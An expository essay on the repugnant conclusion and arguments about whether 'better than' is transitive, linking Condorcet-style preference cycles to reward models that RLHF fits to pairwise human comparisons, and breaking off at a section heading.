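# Giving up the transitivity of "better than": the repugnant conclusion and reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

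## How "better than" can run in a circle, for populations and for rated answers

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that asks which outcomes are better when they differ in how many people exist or how good their lives are. Its best-known difficulty is the repugnant conclusion, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit named in 1984. Most ways of avoiding it create other problems. One way is to give up the transitivity of "better than", an assumption that few people think to question elsewhere. Transitivity means that when x is better than y, and y in turn is better than z, x must also be better than z.

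Engineers who train AI language models on human judgments face a problem of the same form. They show people two answers to a question, ask which is better, and fit a model that gives every answer a score. Because scores are numbers, they always rank the answers in a single order. The judgments may not fit any such order, because people can choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, which is called a cycle.

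### The repugnant conclusion

The repugnant conclusion is that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better, other things equal. That condition excludes factors such as injustice and broken promises from the comparison. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) compares ten billion people with a very high quality of life to a much larger number whose lives are barely worth living.

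A person's welfare level measures how good her whole life is for her. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, sets the zero point at a life with no good or bad components. A life with more welfare than that is worth living. If an excellent life is at 90, a life barely worth living is at 1 or 2. Parfit imagined two kinds of life barely worth living. In one, the ecstasies just about make up for the agonies. The other is painless but drab, with little in it beyond "muzak and potatoes". He asked his readers to picture an enormous population living the second kind of life, so nobody in it suffers.

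The shortest way to the repugnant conclusion is the total principle, under which the better population is the one with the greater sum of welfare. A hundred people at welfare 90 have a sum of 9,000, so any population of more than 9,000 people at welfare 1 is better. The same arithmetic works from any starting point, because a small positive number added to itself enough times exceeds any finite total. Parfit thought the problem also faced people who reject the total principle, because another argument reaches much the same conclusion without it.

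### The Mere Addition Paradox

The argument needs three populations.

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 people at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Mixed | 100 people at 91 and 9,900 people at 1 | 19,000 | 1.9 |
| Large | 10,000 people at 2 | 20,000 | 2 |

The hundred people in Small have slightly better lives in Mixed, which also has 9,900 more people whose lives are barely worth living. So Mixed seems better than Small. The principle behind this judgment, which Arrhenius calls Dominance Addition, is that a population becomes better if everyone in it gains and any number of people with positive welfare join them.

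The next comparison is between Mixed and Large, which each contain 10,000 people. Large seems better because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality, while Mixed has a gap of 90 points between its two groups. Arrhenius calls this principle Non-Anti Egalitarianism. In going from Mixed to Large, however, 100 people lose 89 points each, or 8,900 in all, while 9,900 people gain one point each, or 9,900 in all. The gains make up for the losses only if we assume aggregation, the view that many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones.

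The last comparison is between Small, with a hundred excellent lives, and Large, with ten thousand drab ones. Most people judge Small better. The matching principle, Quality, holds that at least one population of equal and excellent lives is better than any population whose members all have very low positive welfare. The example treats Small as one of these better populations. Anyone who finds a hundred people too few can multiply every headcount by a hundred million, which gives Small Parfit's ten billion people and doesn't change the argument.

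Large is better than Mixed, and Mixed is better than Small, so by transitivity Large is better than Small. This contradicts the verdict that Small is better than Large, even though each of the three verdicts looked sound by itself.

Arrhenius's version of the paradox differs slightly from Parfit's. Parfit began with a population A and added a second group whose lives were less good but still well worth living, leaving the first group as it was. He claimed only that the result, A+, is *not worse* than A. He then compared A+ with B, which has as many people as A+, all at one level. B seemed better than A+, but it also seemed worse than A, because it has twice as many people, all of them worse off. Parfit compared this inconsistency to saying that you are taller than me but shorter than someone who is not taller than me. Repeating the steps leads to larger and worse-off populations, and eventually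 to the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius gives the original people a small gain, which turns "not worse" into "better", and he reaches the repugnant conclusion without repeating the steps. But his second step is harder to accept. In Parfit's step from A+ to B, as many people gain as lose, and they gain more than the others lose. In Arrhenius's step from Mixed to Large, nobody gains more than a single point, so doubts about aggregation will arise sooner.

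### The ways out

One way to escape the contradiction is to accept the repugnant conclusion and rank Large above Small. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion, though their reasons differed. Some distrust the intuition against it, since people grasp very large numbers badly and may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others take the paradoxes as strong arguments for the conclusion.

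A second option is to reject one of the other pairwise principles, most often Dominance Addition. The average principle ranks Small first with an average of 90, then Large with 2, then Mixed with 1.9, so Mixed is not better than Small. But this principle has trouble with lives below zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out that it makes a world with one person in constant torment worse than a world with millions in very slightly milder torment.

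Critical-level views give the same ranking by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's score before adding up. With a critical level of 5, Small scores 8,500, Large scores −30,000 and Mixed scores −31,000. But lives at 1 then lower a population's score, even though they are worth living. Adding ten of them lowers it by 40, while adding one miserable life at −10 lowers it by only 15. On these views, adding the miserable life is therefore better, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

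One can also limit aggregation, so that 9,900 gains of one point do not make up for a hundred losses of 89, and Mixed remains better than Large. Parfit tried a version he called perfectionism, on which a change that destroys one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is for the worse even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. He saw that music declines in quality fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak, which makes it hard to say why the best should outrank any amount of the nearly as good. He admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him. Thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he still defended a strong view of this kind, on which some goods outrank any quantity of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a result of Arrhenius's that makes the difficulty more precise. If some number of excellent days is better than any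 number of drab ones, and quality falls in slight steps from the excellent days to the drab ones, then there must be two neighbouring kinds of day such that some number of the better kind is better than any number of the worse.

The remaining option is to drop transitivity and keep all three verdicts, along with aggregation. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have both proposed this. Without transitivity, the verdicts still form a cycle, but the cycle is no longer a contradiction.

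### Four properties of an ordering

Whether that is acceptable depends on what else we give up along with transitivity, so it helps to distinguish four properties.

Transitivity, as above, is a condition on triples. Acyclicity is a weaker condition on chains of any length. It says that if x₁ is better than x₂, x₂ is better than x₃, and so on down to xₙ, then x₁ is not worse than xₙ, though it need not be *better*.

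Completeness is a different requirement. It means that for any two options, either one is better or the two are equally good, so every pair can be ranked. Arrhenius does not assume it. Parfit's argument needs it to get from "A+ is not worse than A" and "B is better than A+" to "B is *better* than A". Without it, the argument shows only that B is not worse than A.

Maximality requires every set of options to contain at least one that is not worse than any other. Arrhenius finds it the more intuitive requirement, because when it fails, whatever one picks, one could have picked something better. In a finite set, acyclicity guarantees maximality. Suppose we start with any option and keep moving to a better one as long as there is one. Without cycles we can never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one that no other option is better than. Conversely, if every set satisfies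 maximality, there can be no cycles, because the options in a cycle would form a set in which each is worse than another.

The two versions of the paradox give different results on these tests. Someone who keeps all of Parfit's original beliefs holds that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A+ is not worse than A. If A+ is not better than A either, transitivity fails, but there is no cycle, and no option is better than A. Small, Mixed and Large are each worse than one of the other two, so they form a top cycle, which is a cycle that leaves every option in the set worse than some other option. If we add a fourth population of 10,000 people at 95, which is better than all three, the cycle remains but is no longer a top cycle, because the fourth population is the obvious best choice.

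### How pairwise judgments train a language model

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down as a rule, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on people's choices instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, so those tasks do not need human preferences. They use RLHF for style and for subtler preferences that are hard to measure.

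Each entry in a preference dataset usually holds a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. People make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some of the problems with them: two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward length, or confidence in a wrong answer.

To get from choices to scores, engineers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, and its uses have ranged from sport to psychology. Write r(x) for the score of answer x. The model sets the chance that a rater chooses x over y at

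$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding 100 to every score leaves the chances the same, so a score has no meaning on its own.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with its last stage replaced by one that outputs a single number for each answer. This makes it a scalar reward model, and its ranking is always transitive. During training, the model scores both answers in each pair in the dataset, and the formula turns the difference into a probability for the choice that the rater made. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty 0.13; if it is behind by 2, the probability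 is 0.12 and the penalty 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum of the penalties. Pairs that the model gets wrong affect the parameters much more than pairs it already gets right by a wide margin, which have almost no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the model is not a claim that human values are literally scalar. Since one function scores every answer, the model can also make predictions for answers that no rater has seen, and the next step depends on this.

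In that step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Left unchecked, it would drift towards whatever strange text happens to score well, so engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π be the model's probabilities over answers and π_ref those of the starting model. The goal is to maximise

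$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out, multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales. Take two answers that start out equally likely and differ by 2 points. With β at 1 the better one ends up about 7 times as likely as the other; with β at 0.5, about 55 times. As β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

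A lot therefore depends on which answer ranks highest, and the method assumes that the answers can be ranked from best to worst.

### Three raters and a circle

A group's preferences can run in a circle even when each member's ranking is orderly. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this about voting in the eighteenth century. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example, in which a third of the raters rank three answers x, y, z from best to worst, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y. Two-thirds then prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x.

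To get such raters, suppose a prompt asks which future a planner should aim for, and three answers recommend the populations Small, Mixed and Large. One rater ranks populations by average welfare, one ranks them by total welfare, and one limits how far small benefits to many people can outweigh large benefits to a few.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Small | Large | Mixed |
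| Total welfare | Large | Mixed | Small |
| Limited aggregation | Mixed | Small | Large |

Each person's ranking is transitive and matches one of the ways out of the paradox. But by two votes to one, Small beats Large, Large beats Mixed, and Mixed beats Small. Pooling the three people's judgments, which means combining them into one set of preference rates, therefore reproduces the paradox as a Condorcet cycle, a cycle in majority preference. The group also has no Condorcet winner, meaning no option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

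Real raters would not split so evenly. Suppose instead that a large pool of raters compares the three answers two at a time, with these results. The rates are invented for this example.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first (invented) |
|---|---|
| Small over Large | 90% |
| Large over Mixed | 70% |
| Mixed over Small | 60% |

The majorities run in the same circle as before, but here disagreement between raters with transitive rankings cannot fully explain it. A rater with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so if every rater had one, the three majority shares would sum to at most 200%. These sum to 220%. If every rater judged all three pairs, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with all three majorities, and so judged in a circle themselves, whether from conviction or carelessness.

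No set of scores fits these rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 9 to 1 for Small over Large and 7 to 3 for Large over Mixed imply odds of 21 to 1 for Small over Mixed. Raters would then prefer Small to Mixed about 95% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. Another formula would not fix this, because Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, a reward model of any kind can match the majority preference on every pair only if those preferences contain no cycle.

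## The case for giving up transitivity and keeping aggregation

The philosopher Larry Temkin came to doubt transitivity through Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. In *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, Temkin (1987) argued that anyone who shares Parfit's assumptions seems forced to conclude that "all things considered better than" is not transitive, an implication Parfit had missed. The article prompted Stuart Rachels, then an undergraduate at Oxford, to devise a different argument for the same conclusion in 1993. Rachels's argument doesn't involve comparing populations, and Temkin has developed versions of it since.

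Rachels (1998) argues that transitivity is false. Temkin argued the same for many years, but he now thinks he overstated his case. His book *Rethinking the Good* (2012) presents sets of beliefs that are each very hard to give up but cannot all be true. Transitivity is one of these beliefs, but Temkin does not insist that it is the one to drop. In an article of the same title, Temkin (2014) compares his position to that of a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one fall, can't bear to lose it, and catches it by letting go of another. He concludes only that some cherished belief must go. The case for giving up transitivity depends on how hard the others are to abandon.

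### From a year of agony to mild pain

In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson takes one of Rachels's examples as representative. It concerns a single person's pain. Option A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, and C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than B's. The options continue through the alphabet, and at each step the pain lasts a hundred times longer and becomes a little milder. Y is 10⁴⁸ years of mild pain, and Z is 10⁵⁰ years of slightly milder pain.

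B seems worse than A, because a hundredfold increase in duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity. For the same reason, C seems worse than B, and so on until Z seems worse than Y. Transitivity then implies that Z is worse than A. But Rachels judges that Z is better than A, since even a very long period of mild pain is better than a year of agony. If all these judgments are right, the 26 options form a top cycle.

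Carlson identifies three claims behind the argument:

1. For any unpleasant experience, it would be better to have it than to have one that was only a little less intense but lasted much longer.
2. Unpleasant experiences form a spectrum of distinguishable intensities, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is preferable to extreme pain for a significant time.

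Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that these claims don't contradict transitivity, because they don't guarantee that the sequence ever reaches mild discomfort. Suppose extreme pain has an intensity of 100 and mild discomfort an intensity of 1. If the first drop is 1 point, the next half a point, the next a quarter, and so on, the intensity never falls below 98. They compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. Carlson repairs the argument by taking the first claim to mean that one size of drop works from every starting point. With drops of 1 point, the sequence reaches mild discomfort in 99 steps. He finds this reading just as plausible as the weaker one. He adds that people probably can't tell infinitely many intensities apart, so the sequence would have to end anyway.

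Temkin has put the first and third claims to audiences for years. He asks whether they would prefer a certain pain or a slightly less intense one that lasted two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to choose between two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture that the person later forgets, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that well over 95% of people choose the shorter pain and the life without torture, however long the two lives last. In one audience of about forty, everyone made the first choice and all but one made the second. Temkin polled people informally and has a view on the matter, so the results are good evidence that these judgments are common but much weaker evidence that they are correct.

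The argument also works with numbers of people in place of years, so it doesn't depend on anyone living for 10⁵⁰ years. Kraut's review of *Rethinking the Good* describes a version about depression. In the first outcome, ten people are very seriously depressed six days a week. In the second, fifty people are slightly less depressed, five days a week. If fifty people seem too few to make the second outcome worse than the first, the number could be two thousand. Each later outcome has many more people with slightly milder depression, until an enormous number of people feel rather down once a month.

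The same structure leads to the repugnant conclusion. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) imagines a hundred populations. The first has 10¹¹ people at welfare 100, the second has ten times as many at 99, and the hundredth has 10¹¹⁰ people at 1. Each population seems better than the one before it, yet the first seems better than the last. This argument is in one respect stronger than the one about Small, Mixed and Large, because welfare falls by only one point at each step, whereas a hundred people lose 89 points each in the step from Mixed to Large.

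### Why not limit aggregation?

Temkin calls the principle behind the small steps the First Standard View. It allows numbers or duration to outweigh quality when the difference in quality is small. Under his Second Standard View, which applies to the comparison between the two ends, no number of small harms or benefits outweighs a sufficiently large one. Temkin therefore keeps aggregation for every small step and rejects it only when the two options are very far apart.

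Someone who wants to limit aggregation and keep transitivity agrees about the two ends, so she must reject at least one step between them. Suppose she rejects the step from M to N, so that N is not worse than M even though it lasts a hundred times longer. The defender of the argument can then replace a hundred with a million or any larger number. To stop the sequence, she has to hold that *no* length of time at N's intensity would be worse than M, although the two pains feel almost the same. Anyone who ranks some excellent days above any number of drab ones faces the same choice, as Arrhenius's result shows.

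Such a limit looks arbitrary wherever one puts it. Someone who accepts, at every other point on the scale, that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts long enough needs a reason to treat this point differently. Temkin wrote in 1996 that he found it "almost undeniable" that some sequence of this kind exists. He added that this would be so even if one of the general principles had exceptions, because a single sequence is enough to make a cycle.

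To explain why the ends differ when no single step seems to matter, Rachels argues that pains that differ enormously in intensity also differ in kind. On his view, many differences in degree can add up to a difference in kind, so agony differs in kind from mild discomfort even though no two neighbouring pains do.

Another way to keep transitivity is to accept what the steps imply about the two ends, as total utilitarians do when they conclude that enough extra mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Temkin thinks few people will accept this. The same reasoning implies that a long enough oyster-like existence would be better than a million years of flourishing human life. It would also justify letting an innocent person suffer years of unbearable agony and then die so that enough other people could each have one lick of a lollipop. People who reject these conclusions must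 accept either a cycle or a sharp limit between two almost identical options, and Rachels finds the cycle easier to believe.

### Value that depends on the comparison

A cycle is easier to accept with an explanation of how it could arise. Temkin's explanation starts from two ways of thinking about what makes an outcome good.

On the internal aspects view, an outcome's goodness depends only on what that outcome is like in itself. In principle, we could consider Small, Mixed and Large separately, give each a number, and then compare the numbers. "Better than" is therefore transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. The comparison between two outcomes also never depends on a third. A scalar reward model works this way, since the score it gives an answer stays the same whatever the rival answer is.

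On the essentially comparative view, the factors that matter in judging an outcome, or how much they matter, can change with the outcome we compare it to. A may then be better than B, and B better than C, while A is not better than C, because comparing A with C involves other factors. In the spectrum of pains, we compare neighbouring pains by multiplying intensity by duration. When we compare the pains at the two ends, what matters is that one would ruin part of the person's life and the other would hardly affect it.

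The philosopher Oscar Horta suggested that Temkin's two Standard Views contradict each other. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin argues that they do not, because no pair of options falls under both. He points out that John can love Mary and Mary can love Tim without John loving Tim, since love is not transitive. Temkin still accepts that "better than" is asymmetric, meaning that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. That rule concerns only one pair, so the factors relevant to the comparison cannot change between the two judgments.

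Temkin argues that many of the ideals people care about have this comparative structure, including the narrow person-affecting view. On this view, we should make those people who will exist whatever we choose as well off as possible. We need only avoid harming people whose existence depends on our choice, and we harm such a person only if she would have been better off in another available outcome.

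This one view, together with aggregation, produces the whole cycle of Small, Mixed and Large. Suppose that the hundred people in Small would also exist in the other two populations, and that the 9,900 extra people in Mixed are the same as those in Large. We then compare the populations two at a time, as if no third were available:

- **Small and Mixed.** The hundred each gain a point in Mixed. The extra people suffer no harm there, because in Small they would not exist. Mixed is better.
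- **Mixed and Large.** All 10,000 people exist either way, so everyone's welfare counts. If 9,900 gains of one point outweigh a hundred losses of 89, Large is better.
- **Small and Large.** The hundred fall from 90 to 2, and the happiness of the extra people does not count in Large's favour. Small is better.

The welfare of the 9,900 counts in Large's favour when Large is compared with Mixed, but not when Large is compared with Small. Nobody has changed their mind between comparisons or misjudged a number.

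The narrow person-affecting view has well-known problems, however. If a policy changes which people are born, a bleak future may harm nobody, because the people in it would otherwise never have existed. Temkin accepts that the view is implausible in such cases, and claims only that it matters in some comparisons. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that the essentially comparative view gives very limited support to intransitivity. Factors that vary from pair to pair can still produce a consistent ranking. So the essentially comparative view makes cycles possible, but particular cases like the spectrum argument are needed to show that any exist.

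Temkin is also frank about the drawbacks of giving up transitivity. Someone choosing among seven cars may test two, discard the worse one, test the winner against the next car, and continue this way until one remains after six comparisons. Without transitivity this procedure has no justification, because a discarded car might be better than the car finally chosen. Much of economics and decision theory also rests on expected utility theory, which assumes transitivity.

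### Cycles from fixed scores

Temkin associates intransitivity with the essentially comparative view alone. Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argued that the internal aspects view could produce it too. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, found this hard to understand. He replied that if X and Z have different fixed values, Y can't have the same value as both.

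Muñoz shows that an outcome's value can be fixed without being a single number. One of his examples scores three philosophers on depth, elegance and funniness. Dina has 10, 0 and 1; Ellie has 5, 2 and 0; Fumi has 0, 1 and 2. If we add up the scores, Dina comes first with 11, then Ellie with 7 and Fumi with 3. But if the better philosopher is the one who scores higher on most dimensions, Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. The scores never change, and every dimension counts equally in every comparison.

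The populations behave in the same way if we score them on average welfare, total welfare and the welfare of their best-off members.

| Dimension | Small | Mixed | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 90 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Total welfare | 9,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Welfare of the best-off | 90 | 91 | 2 |

Small beats Large on average welfare and the welfare of the best-off. Large beats Mixed on average and total welfare. Mixed beats Small on total welfare and the welfare of the best-off. These comparisons form a Condorcet cycle, with dimensions of value in place of voters.

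Muñoz does not recommend majority rule as a theory of value, because it ignores the size of each difference. In the table, Large's lead of 0.1 in average welfare counts for as much as Mixed's lead of 89 in the welfare of the best-off. He writes that it would be ridiculous to call something better overall because it is ahead in two ways when it is vastly worse in a third. The example proves that fixed values do not guarantee transitivity, but it gives no reason to think that real values combine by majority rule.

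His model of the hundred populations is more plausible. Each population has two fixed scores, its average welfare and its total welfare. If two populations' averages differ by less than 99 points, the one with the higher total is better; otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. Every population is then better than the one before it, and the first is better than the last. The cycle doesn't depend on having many tiny steps, because the first, fiftieth and hundredth populations alone form one. Small, Mixed and Large do not form a cycle under a rule of this type with a cut-off of, say, 50 points. Small's average is at least 88 points higher than either of the others, so the rule ranks Small above both, and anyone who still holds that Mixed is better than Small needs another explanation for it.

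Muñoz also applies the idea to a choice Temkin faced. Temkin could do without a fireplace, install one for $800, or install a double-sided one for $1,100 that would also warm his study. The second side seemed worth another $300, and a fireplace seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much for something he would rarely use. On Muñoz's reading, the comparison depends on cost when the difference in cost is large, and otherwise it can depend on comfort. Kraut thinks it more likely that Temkin didn't know how often he would use each fireplace or how much he would enjoy it. This doubt is reasonable for everyday examples but has less force against the spectrum argument, where all the relevant facts are stipulated.

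If Muñoz is right, transitivity depends on assuming both that an outcome's value stays the same across comparisons and that all values can be placed on a single scale. Giving up either assumption makes room for cycles. In the spectrum cases, Muñoz prefers to give up the second. He argues that having a huge total of welfare is one way for a population to be good, even when quality outweighs it, so the population's score for total welfare should not vanish when we compare it with a much happier population.

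### Is "better" transitive by definition?

All these arguments would be beside the point if transitivity were part of the meaning of "better". John Broome treats it as an analytic truth in both *Weighing Goods* and *Weighing Lives*. If so, someone who says that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A is misusing the word, like someone who describes a married bachelor. Other comparatives lend this some support. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, we know without measuring them that Ann is taller than Carl.

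Temkin is willing to let Broome define "better" as he likes, but considers another sense of the word more important. In this sense, A is better than B if, from an impartial point of view, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable, taking account of everything relevant to that comparison. Whether this relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are, so a definition can't settle it. A person who adopted Broome's usage would still have to decide, for each pair of pains, which there was more reason to prefer, and those decisions could form a cycle.

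Kraut suggests that transitivity may seem more secure than it is because we extend to three things a certainty that we rightly have about two. We are right to be certain that two things cannot each be better than the other all things considered, because the same standards apply whichever we mention first. With three things, the standards can change from one comparison to the next. He imagines a league of three baseball teams in which the first always beats the second because of its pitching, the second always beats the third because of its batting, and the third always beats the first because of its strategy. Kraut doubts that transitivity is a necessary truth more than he doubts that either Standard View is correct, since the Standard Views say only that certain trade-offs are *sometimes* better or worse. He still thinks it sensible to look for a transitive ranking when we have a decision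 to make.

A phrase can have the grammar of a comparative and a clear meaning without being transitive. Muñoz illustrates this with a made-up word from Handfield, who calls one object "more ertnog" than another if it is taller by at least two inches, or if their heights are closer than that and it is heavier. Suppose three objects are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The first is more ertnog than the second, and the second more ertnog than the third, because of their weights. But the third is more ertnog than the first, because it is two inches taller. Someone on Broome's side could answer that "more ertnog" is not a real comparative, since there is no quantity of ertnogness that objects have more or less of. The argument from meaning would then work only if goodness is such a quantity, and Temkin and Muñoz both deny that we can take this for granted.

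## The case for keeping transitivity

Broome's appeal to the meaning of "better" has little force against someone who denies that goodness is a single quantity. Other defenders of transitivity argue from the consequences of violating it, starting with what would happen to a person who acted on intransitive judgments.

### Paying for what you already have

Imagine a planner who holds a permit to bring about Small. She accepts that Mixed is better than Small, Large better than Mixed, and Small better than Large. She always prefers the better population, and she would rather have Small and pay a small fee than have Large. A trader makes her three offers:

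1. Mixed in exchange for Small. Mixed is better, so she accepts.
2. Large in exchange for Mixed. Large is better, so she accepts.
3. Small in exchange for Large, plus the fee. Small is better even with the fee, so she pays.

She now has Small again but less money, and the trader can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells the first example, from 1955, in which a dean charges a new professor $20 for each change of contract. The professor trades a full professorship at $5,000 for an assistant professorship at $6,000, trades that for an associate professorship at $5,500, and then pays to get the first contract back.

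An obvious reply is that the planner should look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last. Once she has Large, she will pay to return to Small, so accepting the second offer would leave her with Small minus the fee, which is worse than Mixed. She therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and keeps Mixed without paying anything.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works even on a planner who reasons this way. The trader repeats any offer she refuses and stops after three rounds. In the last round she will accept whatever he offers, because each offer improves on what she then has. Suppose she accepts Mixed in the first round. If she accepts Large in the second, she will pay to return to Small in the third. If she refuses Large, the trader will offer it again and she will end up with it. Small with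 the fee is better than Large, so she accepts Large in the second round. If she instead refuses Mixed in the first round, the best she can do is take Mixed in the second and Large in the third. Her first choice is therefore between Small with the fee and Large, so she accepts Mixed and ends up paying the fee.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the planner would go on choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after a move that is irrational by the same reasoning. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove the assumption by having the trader ask for the fee at the start. He first offers to let her pay the fee and keep Small. If she refuses, he offers Large for Small, and if she refuses again, he offers Mixed for Small. Trading stops as soon as she accepts an offer. At the last offer she would take Mixed,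 so at the second she would take Large, which is better than Mixed. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between Large and Small with the fee, and she pays. Every choice the reasoning recommends ends the trading, so the argument doesn't depend on how she would behave after a mistake. If she will always pay one more cent to get the better of two neighbouring options, a longer series of such offers costs her over a million dollars.

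Gustafsson objects that if she resolved to refuse every offer, she would have to refuse Mixed at the last one while believing it better than Small, and so act against her own preference. If she instead changed her preferences to fit the plan, she would give up the cycle, which is what the argument is meant to show she should do. Another proposal is a rule against paying for Small, since she would never choose Small with a fee if she had all the options at once. But if she refuses to pay, she will accept Large at the next offer, and she thinks Large is worse than paying for Small.

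One can also describe the outcomes more finely. Even if Small with a fee is otherwise better than Large, it might be worse when she could have had Small for free. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about the difference. Without such a limit, one could redescribe any inconsistent series of choices as consistent.

The narrow person-affecting view gives the planner a reason to care about options she has turned down, since it judges harm to the extra people by the other outcomes available. By the last offer, she has already turned down Large. If Large still counts as an outcome she could have chosen, then taking Mixed harms 9,900 people, who get 1 each instead of 2. Their loss outweighs the single point that each of the original hundred would gain, so she keeps Small. Because she foresees this, she also refuses Large and the fee, and the pump fails. The drawback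 is that her comparison of Mixed with Small now depends on an option she can no longer choose. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open to her matter. The pump therefore works against people whose verdict on each pair stays the same whatever else was on offer, including anyone who adopts Muñoz's rule for populations.

These arguments concern the planner's preferences, so a defender of cycles could deny that it is always rational to choose the better of two options. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, notes that Rachels and others have questioned this, but says that their only grounds for doubt are the cycles themselves. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable proves that a preference is irrational.

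### Adding up the options in a cycle

Huemer's second argument, which involves no trades, rests on a principle he calls Dominance: if A is better than B, and C is better than D, then A and C together are better than B and D together, provided that no relationship among them affects their value. For example, if a Honda is better than a Ford, living in California is better than living in Texas, and neither choice affects the value of the other, then a Honda in California is better than a Ford in Texas.

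Suppose four unrelated things form a cycle in which A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. A and C together are better than B and D together, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But B is also better than C, and D is better than A, so B and D together are better than A and C together, and each combination is better than the other.

Rachels's 26 pains give the same result. If we pair A with B, C with D, and so on to Y with Z, the second pain in each pair is worse, so B, D, F and the rest up to Z are together worse than A, C, E and the rest up to Y. If we instead pair B with C, D with E, and so on, ending with Z and A, the second pain in each pair is again worse, so A, C, E and the rest up to Y are together worse than B, D, F and the rest up to Z.

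Temkin accepts that two things cannot each be better than the other, so he has to reject Dominance. The essentially comparative view allows this. If the factors that matter change with the comparison, then two collections of pains are a new pair, and the verdicts on their members need not apply to the collections. But rejecting Dominance is a large concession, because the principle applies only to things whose values are independent of one another, and it is hard to see why we could not judge such things one at a time.

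A similar argument applies to populations if we put them on three planets that never have contact, each with its own set of possible inhabitants.

| Arrangement | Planet 1 | Planet 2 | Planet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Small | Large | Mixed |
| Second | Large | Mixed | Small |
| Third | Mixed | Small | Large |

The first arrangement is better than the second on every planet: Small is better than Large, Large is better than Mixed, and Mixed is better than Small. Dominance therefore implies that the first is better overall. Yet the two arrangements contain the same number of people at every level of welfare, so anyone who thinks it makes no difference who lives which life must also call them equally good, which is a contradiction. Someone who holds the narrow person-affecting view can avoid the contradiction because she thinks it does make a difference. But the same reasoning implies that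 the second arrangement is better than the third and the third is better than the first, so she has to accept a cycle among three worlds that differ only in who lives which life.

### Accepting that Large is better

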